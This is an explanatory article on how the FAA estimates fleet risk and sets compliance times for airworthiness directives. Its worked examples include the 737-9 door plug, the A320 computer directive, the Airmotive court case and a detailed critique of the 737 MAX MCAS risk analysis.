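The manufacturer usually develops the remedy. If it can't or won't, or has gone out of business, the FAA has to develop one. The engineer compares the possible remedies by effectiveness, cost, speed and complexity. The FAA describes the ideal remedy as cheap, easy, quick, completely effective and free of side effects, and admits that no real remedy is all of these.

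For a mandatory fix, the engineer must then show that the fleet will not accumulate too much risk before the airlines finish the work. The total time available, called the management time, starts when the board decides that the condition is unsafe. It includes the time for the manufacturer to design the fix, the FAA to write the directive and the airlines to carry it out.

Suppose 400 airplanes with fewer than 150 seats each fly eight hours a day, and a defect has an individual risk of one in 100 million per flight hour. The fleet then accumulates 0.000032 weighted events a day:

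management time = 0.02 ÷ 0.000032 = 625 days

If the design and the directive take 430 days, 195 days' worth of allowable risk remains. The airlines can have twice that long, 390 days, to make the repair, because if they work at a steady pace, the average airplane flies with the defect for only half of that time.

By the same arithmetic, each day of delay before the directive takes effect shortens the longest acceptable compliance time by two days. If the FAA and the manufacturer took 100 days longer, that limit would fall from 390 days to 190. Such a delay can force mechanics to hurry even though the defect has become no more dangerous.

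If a plan exceeds the guideline, the engineer can shorten an inspection interval (from 200 flight hours to 100, say), move a replacement to an earlier maintenance visit, or add an interim measure. In the example, if an inspection after 60 days removed 80 percent of the risk, the fleet would then need more than seven further years to reach the guideline.

If the engineer learns during the program that the risk is higher than first thought, or if the parts arrive late, the FAA expects the engineer to consider an interim measure. The branch manager must also tell a superior that the agency is temporarily accepting the extra risk.

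The draft handbook and the MSAD order differ slightly on small fleets. Under the handbook, an engineer would not calculate management time for a fleet of ten old airplanes with a high individual risk and a low fleet risk. The MSAD order, which prevails, requires the calculation if either risk is above its guideline. The calculated time would be of little use for such a fleet, because it would not account for the individual risk.

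### Checking whether the fix worked

After the directive takes effect, an engineer must check the fleet's records to see whether the risk has fallen as expected and whether the fix has created a new hazard. FAA inspectors can help by asking airlines a standard set of questions about the repair. The answers also show how fast the airlines are complying. If the engineer finds a new problem, it goes to the preliminary assessment, the second step of MSAD.

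The absence of accidents is almost no evidence that a fix worked, because the FAA usually acts when the chance of an accident is only a few percent over the fleet's remaining life. Engineers have to watch for a more common event earlier in the causal chain, and even then it can take years to tell whether the fix worked. The fleet with the faulty entertainment units would have about 0.45 short circuits a year at its past rate. If the fleet stayed the same size, an engineer would need to see almost seven years without a short circuit to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. For a defect this rare, laboratory tests of the new part may be more informative than the fleet's record.

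### Acting before the calculation

The third step of MSAD lets the FAA act on urgent hazards before the full risk analysis. The MSAD order does not define "urgent" with a number, but once engineers have an estimate, they can compare it with the draft handbook's guideline of one in a million per flight hour. The later analysis helps the FAA choose a lasting remedy and decide whether the first restriction was too strict or too weak. Engineers might look for numbers that justify what the agency has already done. In the draft handbook, the FAA tells them not to adjust inputs to match earlier decisions based on judgment.

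The risk analysis is optional for a few kinds of directive, even without an emergency. These include some directives on fuel-tank ignition and widespread metal fatigue, where the FAA decided in an earlier rule that action was necessary, and directives that only add airplanes missed by an earlier one. The board still has to agree to each of them.

#### The Boeing 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that airlines use for an emergency exit when they fit more seats in the plane. The cabin lost pressure and several people had minor injuries, but everyone aboard survived.

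The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive for about 171 airplanes worldwide. It barred 737-9s with this plug from flying until operators had inspected them and corrected any problems using an FAA-approved method. Nobody yet knew why the plug had come out. Alaska and United soon reported loose hardware on other airplanes, which supported the FAA's concern about the rest of the fleet. On 24 January the FAA approved a detailed inspection procedure, and the airplanes began to return to service.

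In February the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to keep the plug in place appeared to have been missing before the flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair rivets, and photographs taken afterwards showed it closed without all of its bolts. An inspection could find missing bolts on other airplanes, but it could not correct how Boeing managed such work. The FAA addressed that separately by overseeing the factory more closely and limiting 737 MAX production.

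#### The Airbus A320-family flight-control computers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the airplane lost little altitude, but the crew diverted to Tampa and about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. It concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers with a particular software version.

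On 28 November, 29 days after the event, Airbus alerted airlines and EASA issued an emergency directive, and the FAA followed with its own. About 6,000 airplanes needed the fix, more than half of the A320-family fleet. Airlines had to replace or modify the computers before they flew passengers again, although EASA allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a repair base. Most airplanes needed only an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours to install, but some older ones needed new hardware. Within days, airlines had fixed nearly all the affected airplanes.

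EASA described the computer malfunction as only a possible contributing factor, so the explanation was still provisional when the order came. But the possible harm was severe, since in EASA's worst case the elevator would move violently enough to overload the airplane's structure.

#### What explains the different timing

The FAA grounded the 737-9s within a day, while EASA and the FAA acted on the larger A320 fleet after four weeks. Based on fleet risk alone, we would expect the opposite timing. If both defects had an individual risk of one in ten million per flight hour, and each airplane carried 180 people and flew eight hours a day, the A320s would reach three expected deaths in about three and a half days and the 737-9s in about four months.

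The difference probably has more to do with what the first evidence showed. A hole in the side of an airplane is an obvious structural failure, and other airplanes of the type had the same plug. A brief pitch-down could have had many causes, and engineers had to trace it to the computer before they knew which airplanes to include. They could then be fairly sure that other airplanes running the same software had the same weakness. They also had a remedy ready, while the 737-9 operators had to wait almost three weeks for an approved inspection.

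During the 29 days before the order, 6,000 airplanes flying eight hours a day would have logged about 1.4 million hours. None of those hours would count towards the guideline for the control program, because the FAA starts counting only when the board finds an unsafe condition. That is reasonable for planning a repair, since nobody can schedule one for an unknown defect. But it also means that the risk the fleet accumulates during a slow investigation doesn't count against the control program.

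### How courts review the finding

A company that objects to a directive can ask a federal appeals court to review it. By law, the court must accept the FAA's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could consider adequate. The judges therefore don't estimate the risk themselves.

The main example concerns cylinder assemblies that Airmotive Engineering made as replacement parts for Continental piston engines. Mechanics had found cracked cylinder heads and heads that had separated from the barrel. The FAA adopted a final rule against certain assemblies in *Airworthiness Directives; Continental Motors, Inc. Reciprocating Engines* (2016). Operators had to remove them in phases and could not install more, according to Midpage (2018), a case-summary service. AVweb's *FAA Pressing Forward With ECI Cylinder AD* put the cost of the proposal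 at $82.6 million for 6,000 engines, or nearly $14,000 each. Many commenters considered this excessive for the number of failures.

Airmotive took the FAA to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. According to Judge Rogers's opinion for the court (2018), the company disputed both how the FAA had applied its risk method and the evidence for an unsafe condition. Airmotive also objected that the agency had not analyzed the risks of replacing the cylinders.

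The method came from the FAA's general safety policy, Order 8040.4A, under which analysts sort a hazard into categories of severity and likelihood. It was not TARAM, which covers only transport airplanes. The FAA had rated a cylinder failure "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. Midpage reports that a failure could reduce the engine's power by about 20 percent, and an airplane can often land safely after a loss of that size. The rating therefore depended on how likely a failure was to lead to something worse, much as a TARAM result depends on the conditional probability.

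The court denied the petition. According to Justia's summary, *Airmotive Engineering Corp. v. FAA* (2018), the judges found substantial evidence for the "hazardous" rating and held that the FAA had applied its method properly. They noted that the agency had gathered evidence over several years and several rounds of public comment.

Some of the objections still raise good questions about risk analysis. Midpage reports an FAA conclusion that Airmotive's cylinders failed about 32 times as often as the original manufacturer's. That is strong evidence that the cylinders were inferior, but not by itself that they were unsafe, because 32 times a very small rate may still be small. Mechanics could also make mistakes while replacing thousands of cylinders, so fixing a rare failure could in principle cause more harm than it prevents. An independent FAA team had recommended a slower schedule. A court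 that reviews for substantial evidence can uphold the directive without deciding whether that schedule would have been safer.

In an earlier case with the same outcome, the FAA issued a directive on engines that Fliteline Maintenance and two individuals had repaired, assembled or modified, after a 1992 crash killed the pilot of an Ayres airplane with a modified turboprop engine. All three petitioned the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. The court found substantial evidence for the FAA's ruling and denied the petition in an unpublished opinion by Judge Benavides (2004).

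Under this standard, a company probably has a better chance by showing that the FAA ignored important evidence or broke its own procedure than by offering a different risk estimate. For a time, the FAA's procedures left some room for a procedural argument. In 2022 the National Academies found it unclear whether the general safety policy had superseded MSAD and TARAM. The FAA has since stated in the revised MSAD order that the general policy permits certification staff to use both.

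## Design errors and pilot response: the Boeing 737 MAX calculation

Most defects begin at some moment, for example when a capacitor short-circuits or a crack forms. A design error is in every airplane from delivery, so an engineer can't estimate its frequency by counting occurrences. The error usually does no harm, and becomes dangerous only when something else goes wrong, such as the failure of a sensor that the software relies on too heavily.

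For such "always present" conditions, engineers use the frequency of another event in the causal chain, and the FAA's draft handbook tells them to make sure that the conditional probabilities cover every step from the design error to the unsafe outcome. For software that reacts badly to a failed sensor, the calculation would be:

fleet risk = sensor failures per hour × flight hours left × chance that the software reacts wrongly × chance that the crew does not recover × fatal injury ratio

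If the software always reacts wrongly, the third factor is 1. A software fix brings it close to zero, although the sensors still fail as often as before. Until then, the result depends heavily on how the crew responds. An engineer can look up how often a sensor fails, but service records contain little evidence of how crews handle a fault that almost none of them has faced.

### The sensor, the software and the first crash

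The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its larger engines changed how the airplane handled, compared with earlier 737s, at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

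On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had flown the same airplane with the same fault the evening before and landed safely. About a week after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots what to do when the stabilizer moves by itself. The agency later said it had already decided that the permanent fix would be a design change.

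### The analysis of December 2018

The main public account of the FAA's risk calculation is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. FAA engineers prepared the analysis on 3 December 2018, using a form of TARAM, and presented it to the Seattle certification office's corrective action review board on 11 December. The presentation's title referred to MCAS's response to an angle-of-attack sensor that had "failed high", so the engineers seem to have started from the sensor failure, as the current draft handbook recommends.

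The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS moved the stabilizer without cause. It used a fatal injury ratio of 1.05, meaning that everyone aboard would die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 in the airplane. For an eventual fleet of 4,800 airplanes and a life of 30 years, it calculated more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths if Boeing did not change MCAS. This was the risk that remained with the emergency directive and its reminder to pilots already in force.

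Multiplying fifteen crashes by a ratio of 1.05 gives about 16 weighted events, roughly 800 times the guideline of 0.02. The board therefore had little reason to doubt that the MAX needed a mandatory fix.

Good Morning America gives the life of the fleet as about 45 years. Both figures could be right if each airplane flies for 30 years and Boeing takes 15 years to build them all. The total exposure would then be 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 airplane-years, and the crash rate

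15 ÷ 144,000 = 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ per airplane per year

The same figures give a rough estimate of how often the engineers expected the sensor to fail. If the crew's response was the only uncertain step after the failure, 15 crashes at a rate of one per 100 failures imply 1,500 failures over the life of the fleet, or one failure every 96 airplane-years.

### The months before the software fix

The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. The relevant risk for that decision was the risk over those few months, for a fleet much smaller than 4,800 aircraft.

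Boeing delivered nearly 150 airplanes between the Lion Air crash and March 2019, when the fleet reached 387. If deliveries had continued at that pace, the fleet would have grown from about 290 airplanes on the day of the board meeting to about 550 at the end of July, and flown some 265 airplane-years in between. The expected number of crashes would have been

265 × 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.028

At about 193 deaths per crash, this equals 5.3 expected deaths. The 2011 handbook's guideline for a control program was three, which the fleet would have reached in early May. So the plan to wait until July exceeded the guideline, though not by much. (The excess is larger if one counts the time airlines would have needed to install the new software.)

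If the engineers instead calculated the fleet's life by multiplying all 4,800 airplanes by 45 years, the crash rate would be a third lower and the fleet would have reached three expected deaths in early July, just when the FAA expected the fix. That method would have overstated the exposure, and the match in dates may well be a coincidence.

The risk to each passenger was low under the FAA's assumptions. If each airplane flew 3,000 hours a year, this risk was about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, roughly a third of the draft handbook's guideline for uncorrected individual risk.

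The House committee described the result as one fatal crash every two years for 30 years. That is the average over the whole period, but the risk would have grown with the fleet. At the same rate, 387 airplanes would have one crash in about 25 years. The estimated total of 15 crashes was a very good reason to require a fix, but it does not show that an immediate grounding was warranted by the FAA's own numbers. By those numbers, the chance that an airplane would crash before the end of July was about 3 percent.

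Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. The crash came 89 days after the board meeting. The chance of a crash within those 89 days was less than 1 percent under the FAA's model.

If the count starts at the board meeting, the MAX fleet would have reached the 2025 draft's stricter guideline, one expected death, in early February, about a month before the second crash. Under that guideline, the FAA would have had a reason to demand something stronger than the reminder to pilots, but only if someone had calculated the date and acted on it.

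### Comparing the model with the record

An unlikely event can happen even if the model is right, so the second crash alone doesn't prove the calculation wrong. The draft handbook's check against past events is more informative, because the MAX had a short history and most of it is known.

The MAX had been in passenger service for 17 months when the Lion Air airplane crashed. If the fleet grew steadily to about 240 over that time, it had flown some 170 airplane-years, for which the model gives 0.018 crashes. By the day of the Ethiopian crash, the total was about 280 airplane-years:

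| Up to 10 March 2019 | Implied by the model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failures that triggered MCAS | about 2.9 | 2, affecting three flights |
| Crashes | about 0.03 | 2 |

The implied frequency of sensor failures fits the record well, but the assumption about how crews would respond does not. Two of the three crews who faced the fault lost the airplane. If crews failed to recover only 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least two crashes in three such flights would be about 3 in 10,000. Three cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, since it could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent, but they are enough to rule out 1 percent.

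At the board meeting, the engineers had evidence from only the two Lion Air flights, one of which had crashed. Under the 1 percent assumption, the chance of at least one crash in two flights was about 2 percent. The engineers could reasonably have answered that neither crew had received the directive, and that better-informed pilots would do better. That hope was plausible, but the only evidence for it was the belief that pilots would recognize the fault and follow the procedure.

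The effect of this one input is easy to calculate. The rows below keep everything else in the model the same:

| Crews who fail to recover | Expected crashes, 11 December to end of July | Time until three expected deaths | Individual risk per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.028 | 147 days | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10 | 0.28 | 18 days | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 2 | 1.4 | 4 days | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |

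If one crew in ten had failed, the fleet's accumulated risk would have reached the control-program guideline before the end of December. If half had failed, waiting for the software would have been indefensible. Even if every crew had failed, the individual risk would have been 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the level at which the draft handbook says an airplane should not carry passengers, so the case for grounding would have had to rest on the fleet risk.

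### Where the 1 percent went wrong

Boeing had evidence that pilots might not respond in time if MCAS activated without cause. In a simulator test of this failure in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognize and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. According to the House committee, Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of telling the FAA.

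A test pilot in a simulator should do better than an average crew during a real emergency, so the test pilot's slow reaction should have made anyone cautious about assuming that 99 crews in 100 would succeed, even though one case doesn't establish a failure rate. The pilots in both crashes also faced several alarms at once, which probably added to the confusion, according to Good Morning America's report on the NTSB's findings.

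The FAA had little data of its own to challenge the assumption. In a 2023 review summarized by HSToday, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human factors, including how pilots react to abnormal situations. In the 2025 draft, the FAA lists conditional probabilities that depend on human reliability as typical candidates for a sensitivity study. The table above is a small study of this kind, and it would have shown the board that its decision depended almost entirely on a number it had very little evidence for.

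Boeing's defense of the design relied on the same view of pilots. At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018, a Boeing official denied that MCAS was vulnerable to a single failure, because "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". In January 2019, the company told the FAA that the differences MCAS introduced did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety, and proposed only written training. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief engineer, later told the House committee's staff that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. He was right, but his statement does not address how often pilots would intervene in time.

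Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave a similar account. He said the flight deck design relied on pilots to do certain things, the directive was an interim measure, and Boeing had started work on the software immediately. He also believed the staff had used the TARAM process correctly. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. But in later written answers, the agency said it had known that a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down.

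The Inspector General's review partly supports this defense. It found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were consistent with its process for assessing risk, although the process left much to engineers' judgment and the guidance was more than ten years old. But if engineers followed the process and still reached such a poor estimate, their compliance is not very reassuring.

The House committee thinks the FAA gambled with the public's safety by letting the MAX keep flying after the agency saw the result. This criticism is strongest where it concerns the 1 percent figure and weaker where it relies on the projected total of 15 crashes. By the figures the board had, waiting until July moderately exceeded a nonbinding guideline, but the decision proved disastrous because those figures were wrong.

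The National Academies note that only the administrator can ground an airplane type, and that engineers neither have nor should have a numerical threshold for grounding. Senior officials therefore need to understand what the engineers have found. But Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details of the MAX analysis, and the FAA did not answer the committee's question about who had known of it. An official who knows only that a process is under way can't ask where the most important number came from. The Inspector General recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as a grounding.

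TARAM's formula handled the design error itself well enough, since it implied roughly the right number of sensor failures. A failure rate for crews is harder to treat this way, because separate sensors fail mostly for separate reasons, while crews who meet the same fault have the same manual, similar training and the same confusing alarms. If the procedure is too hard to follow at low altitude, it will be too hard for most of them. The uncertainty was therefore mainly about whether the procedure worked, and an average of one failure in 100 did not show the board how bad the outcome would be if it didn't. With simulator tests of ordinary crews and a range of estimates, the engineers could have used the same formula to reach a much better answer.

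### The grounding

Within two days of the second crash, authorities in China, Britain, Australia and elsewhere had grounded the MAX. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning, Boeing showed the agency that the two flights had followed similar paths, and reported that a part found at the crash site indicated that the flaps had been up, as they had to be for MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

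According to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, the Inspector General found that the agency had waited to obtain and interpret more detailed data, and had not overruled recommendations from its staff. The wait is understandable, because two crashes of the same type can have different causes. But under the FAA's model a second MCAS crash was so unlikely that a second unexplained crash should have raised serious doubt about the model. Even without knowing the cause, the FAA could have seen that its reason for letting the airplane fly had become much weaker. It later used similar reasoning to ground the 737-9s with door plugs.

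### What Congress must now be told

The House committee released the FAA's analysis in December 2019, a year after the board saw it. Section 130 of the 2020 certification reform act requires the FAA to notify the responsible committees of such findings after a fatal accident if a directive to correct the design is likely.

The Lion Air crash would have met both conditions, because people had died and the FAA had decided on a design change before the analysis was complete. Under the FAA's current order, the certification office would send the report to its division. The division would forward it so that Congress could be notified, and would send a copy to the division responsible for policy and standards. More people outside the local office would therefore see the result, which may be as useful as notifying Congress.

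The duty begins only after someone has died, and the passage of the act that the FAA quotes sets no deadline and does not require the agency to publish the analysis or ground the airplane. A notice could also mislead its readers. In December 2018, the estimated total of 15 crashes would have sounded like an emergency, while the 3 percent chance of a crash before the fix would have sounded like an acceptable delay, although both figures came from the same model. Congress would have learned more from the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would recover and the evidence for it.

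### What the crashes showed about the certification

The FAA's own calculation was hard to reconcile with the MAX's certification. If each airplane flies 3,000 hours a year, the calculated crash rate is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, even assuming that 99 in 100 crews recover. That is roughly 35 times the usual target for a catastrophic failure condition. The design also seemed to violate the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

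Boeing had avoided that conclusion by relying on the pilots. In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December 2018, the company acknowledged several gaps in its assessment of MCAS. Its engineers had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not analyzed it in their assessment of single and multiple failures. They had judged repeated activation no worse than a single activation. They also had not repeated the assessment after changing MCAS during flight testing. Boeing nevertheless found no violation of its process or of the regulations.

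The FAA's Boeing oversight office reached a similar view in a February 2019 draft report, which it never completed. The draft found no noncompliance, though it noted some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The Inspector General's 2021 review, as summarized by HSToday, also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee concluded that the process was defective because it allowed such an airplane to be found compliant.

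The FAA's instruction not to use TARAM to validate or invalidate an earlier certification is sound, because fleet risk depends on how many airplanes are flying and for how long. A badly designed airplane could have a low fleet risk merely because few were sold, so a low result would not show whether the design met the rules.

One input to the risk calculation, how often crews recover from a fault, matters as much for certification as for the risk to the current fleet. Under the FAA's 2023 order, engineers must give their conditional probabilities for pilot responses to certification staff, who can then correct the assumptions in system safety assessments. Engineers must also make the data available to colleagues who work on similar products or decide what to delegate to a manufacturer. The order is compatible with the handbook because other staff then decide whether the design still complies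 and whether future designs need a different assumption.

This works only if the shared number comes from evidence. If the engineers had passed on their 1 percent in December 2018, certification staff might have taken it as field evidence for the belief that pilots would cope, when it probably came from that same belief. Recording where each probability came from would reduce this danger. The order also can't make up for test results that a manufacturer keeps to itself, as Boeing did with the ten-second result.

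Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA itself decided whether the design changes complied with the rules, instead of delegating those findings to Boeing. It also required Boeing to show how the changes affected the whole speed trim system, which included MCAS. The FAA completed the recertification on 18 November 2020, but pilots' reaction times remained in dispute. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. Pilots who know what is coming will usually react faster than a crew taken by surprise, so a test can easily confirm the old assumption about reaction times unless someone independent controls what the pilots hear beforehand.

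## How uncertain the calculated risk is

The 737 MAX calculation depended on a guess about pilots. Inputs that come from counting events are uncertain too, because engineers usually have few events to count. A confidence interval measures this part of the uncertainty. In the FAA's entertainment-unit example, the interval is wide enough that the risk could be above or below the guideline.

### What nine short circuits can show

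The engineer in that example divided nine short circuits by 8.64 million flight hours to get the frequency. Another fleet with exactly the same true rate might by chance have had five short circuits, or 14. If the events occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

where μ is the number expected on average. The lower end of a 95 percent interval is the μ at which nine or more events would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 4.1. The upper end is the μ at which nine or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which is 17.1. An engineer who always calculated intervals in this way would include the true value at least 95 percent of the time.

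Dividing both ends by the hours flown gives a frequency between 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Fleet risk is proportional to frequency, so while the best estimate is 0.030 weighted events, the risk could be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.057, a range that includes the guideline of 0.02.

The same method works when no events have occurred. The upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is then 3.0 events, more than four times the 0.693 that the FAA suggests as a best estimate. The 0.693 is the upper limit at 50 percent confidence, although the draft handbook calls it a "lower bound", which seems to be a mistake.

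### One burn-through in nine

One of the nine short circuits burned through the unit's case. To find an interval for this share, the engineer needs the binomial distribution, which applies when each of n trials has the same chance p of a certain result:

P(k) = n! ÷ [k! × (n − k)!] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

With one burn-through in nine trials, the 95 percent interval for p runs from 0.28 percent to 48 percent. The upper end is about 170 times the lower end, while the upper end of the interval for the frequency is four times its lower end.

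The table shows how much each input could change the fleet risk if the others stayed at their best estimates. The first two ranges are confidence intervals. The last two are illustrative judgments, except for the 1 in 4, which is the other fire probability given in the FAA's example.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Fleet risk, weighted events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuits in 8.64 million hours | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 0.014 to 0.057 |
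| Burn-throughs per short circuit | 1 in 9 | 0.28% to 48% | 0.0008 to 0.13 |
| Uncontrollable fires per burn-through | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 4 | 0.006 to 0.15 |
| Crashes per uncontrollable fire | 90% | 50% to 100% | 0.017 to 0.033 |

The burn-through probability has the widest range, mostly because it could be very low. The guess about fires matters just as much to whether the risk could be much higher than estimated.

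Multiplying the upper ends of the first two ranges would give a fleet risk of 0.25, which is too pessimistic because both inputs would have to be at their limits at once. In this example, the engineer can combine them more simply, because the number of short circuits cancels out of the best estimate and leaves one burn-through in 8.64 million hours. The Poisson interval for one event is 0.025 to 5.6, which gives a fleet risk between 0.0008 and 0.17.

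Waiting for more service data would hardly help, because a fleet of this size can expect a short circuit only about every two years and a burn-through about every 20. Laboratory tests would be much faster. If engineers short-circuited 100 units and 11 burned through, the interval for the chance that a short circuit leads to a burn-through would narrow to between 5.6 and 19 percent. Combined with the uncertainty about how often short circuits occur, this would put the fleet risk at very roughly 0.011 to 0.07. The guideline would still be inside that range, but the upper end would be about six times the lower end instead of 220 times.

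After that, the fire probability would be the main problem. If one of twenty tests of burning units in a realistic ceiling led to an uncontrollable fire, the interval for that probability would run from 0.1 to 25 percent, almost no improvement on the guesses. Sixty tests without an uncontrollable fire would be more useful, because they would put the probability below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

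Confidence intervals account only for chance, not for missing reports, a wrong causal chain, or the fact that the engineer studied this unit because it had burned through. Suppose 100 kinds of equipment each had a one-in-ten chance of a burn-through by now. About ten would have had one, and an engineer who studied any of those ten would estimate a rate nearly ten times too high. This is a reason to suspect that a first estimate after a single alarming event is too high, although it doesn't show by how much in a particular case.

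### The National Academies' evaluation

In the certification reform act of December 2020, Congress ordered an independent study of TARAM. The National Academies appointed a committee of 12, chaired by George Ligler of Texas A&M University. It included people who had worked for Boeing, General Electric's aviation business and American Airlines, as well as Jeff Guzzetti, the former crash investigator who later commented on the MD-11 accident. Its task was to review TARAM's role, calculations and effectiveness, and to recommend improvements.

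The committee studied the FAA's 2011 policy and handbook, the MSAD order then in force and the Seattle office's manual. It heard from FAA leaders and technical experts, congressional staff, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear power plants. It did not assess how the FAA had applied TARAM to any particular accident. The FAA gave the committee a copy of the 737 MAX analysis but declined to discuss it, so the committee could not comment on the case that had led to the study.

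The National Academies found that the handbook did not always specify which sources of input data to use, and that some required sources were outdated or unavailable. Two engineers could therefore get different results for the same defect. Most inputs also had no stated uncertainty. The committee wanted formal data agreements with manufacturers, suppliers and airlines, and suggested that a team of data specialists oversee the inputs for all FAA offices.

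The FAA developed TARAM without these companies, although it depended on their data. According to the National Academies, a joint rulemaking committee on TARAM was proposed in 2015 but never set up. The method for engines, by contrast, began with a working group that an industry association formed in 1991, in which manufacturers and FAA staff examined ten years of events together. A later group extended the database through 2000.

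The National Academies also compared TARAM's causal chains with the models engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Those engineers combine fault trees with event trees, which follow a possible accident forward from its first event. They can use the combined model to estimate how often a common cause will disable two supposedly separate systems.

TARAM had no such model for common causes. Under the Seattle manual, a condition was instead unsafe if a foreseeable single failure, cascade or common cause could be catastrophic, regardless of the TARAM result. This rule is a sensible safeguard against underestimating the probability, and a sensor like the one on the 737 MAX would probably have met the criterion. But the rule can't help the FAA decide how long airlines may take to make a repair.

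TARAM also lacked a proper method for estimating human error. In nuclear power, analysts divide a crew's response into small tasks and give each a basic error probability, often from simulator data. They adjust these probabilities for things like stress, fatigue and training, then combine them into a probability that the whole response fails. The committee recommended that the FAA collect similar data on pilots, cabin crew and mechanics.

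Certification requires more rigorous development for software whose errors could have worse effects, but this doesn't produce a failure probability. Researchers for the NRC have tried to estimate one by starting from expert judgment about how the software was developed and updating it with test results. The committee warned that tests may not represent the conditions in which the software will run. It also warned that the existing methods need more research, so in its recommendation on software, it asked the FAA for something that nobody yet knew how to do well.

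The FAA's staff and publications were also limited compared with the NRC's. The National Academies found that the FAA had no formal training curriculum for TARAM, and that its only national guidance besides the handbook was a set of unpublished slides. The NRC publishes guidance for its reactor oversight program, yearly assessments of how well the program works, and evaluations by outside bodies.

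### What the FAA has changed

The committee's 13 recommendations had deadlines of 6 to 18 months, and all of those deadlines had passed when the FAA published its draft handbook in March 2025. The FAA says in the revised MSAD order that it has incorporated changes the National Academies recommended. The table compares the main recommendations with the order, including Change 1, and the draft handbook.

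| The committee's recommendation | The FAA's response in the order and draft handbook |
|---|---|
| Align TARAM and MSAD with general safety policy | The order explains that the general policy permits both. |
| Appoint several TARAM experts | Both documents refer engineers to a specialist section for help but don't say how many experts it has. |
| Make detailed agreements on data | The order encourages voluntary agreements with manufacturers. The draft describes a platform for searching data and old analyses, which is not yet fully in place. |
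| Evaluate numerical methods for common causes | The draft suggests consulting the specialist section when probabilities are not independent. |
| Collect data on human performance | The order requires engineers to share conditional probabilities for pilot responses. The draft suggests sensitivity studies for them. |
| Use certification analyses and develop tools that support software reliability analysis | The draft allows engineers to use fault trees from certification, with caution. It has no section on software errors. |
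| Analyze uncertainty and explain how it should affect decisions | Both documents recommend sensitivity studies. |
| Study an independent review process | The order requires a check by someone who did not do the analysis, and recommends that those who present a case not decide it. |
| Train engineers and managers in risk analysis | The order requires training for review board members but gives no curriculum. |

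The FAA has changed its procedures more than its models. The required check is an improvement because a second engineer might notice an inconsistent fire probability or a missing unit. But the reviewer can be a colleague in the same service, whereas the committee's example was outside evaluations of the NRC. The FAA may also have started research or training that neither document mentions.

The FAA has improved less at publication. Outsiders could read and comment on the draft handbook, but the FAA keeps its fatal injury ratio data on a website for employees. A manufacturer or researcher can therefore follow the formula but cannot check one of its main inputs.

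### Sensitivity studies and propagated uncertainty

The National Academies committee and the FAA disagree most clearly about how to treat uncertain inputs. The committee wanted the FAA to "propagate" the uncertainty, for instance with a Monte Carlo simulation. Many times over, a computer draws a value for every input from a range of plausible values and calculates the risk. The results show how likely different levels of risk are.

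Under the National Academies' proposal, the review board would compare the whole range with the guideline. If the whole range is below the guideline, the board can accept the risk with reasonable confidence, and if it is all above, the board can act. If the guideline falls within the range, the FAA should collect more data, improve the model, or give more weight to other safety principles such as margins and backups.

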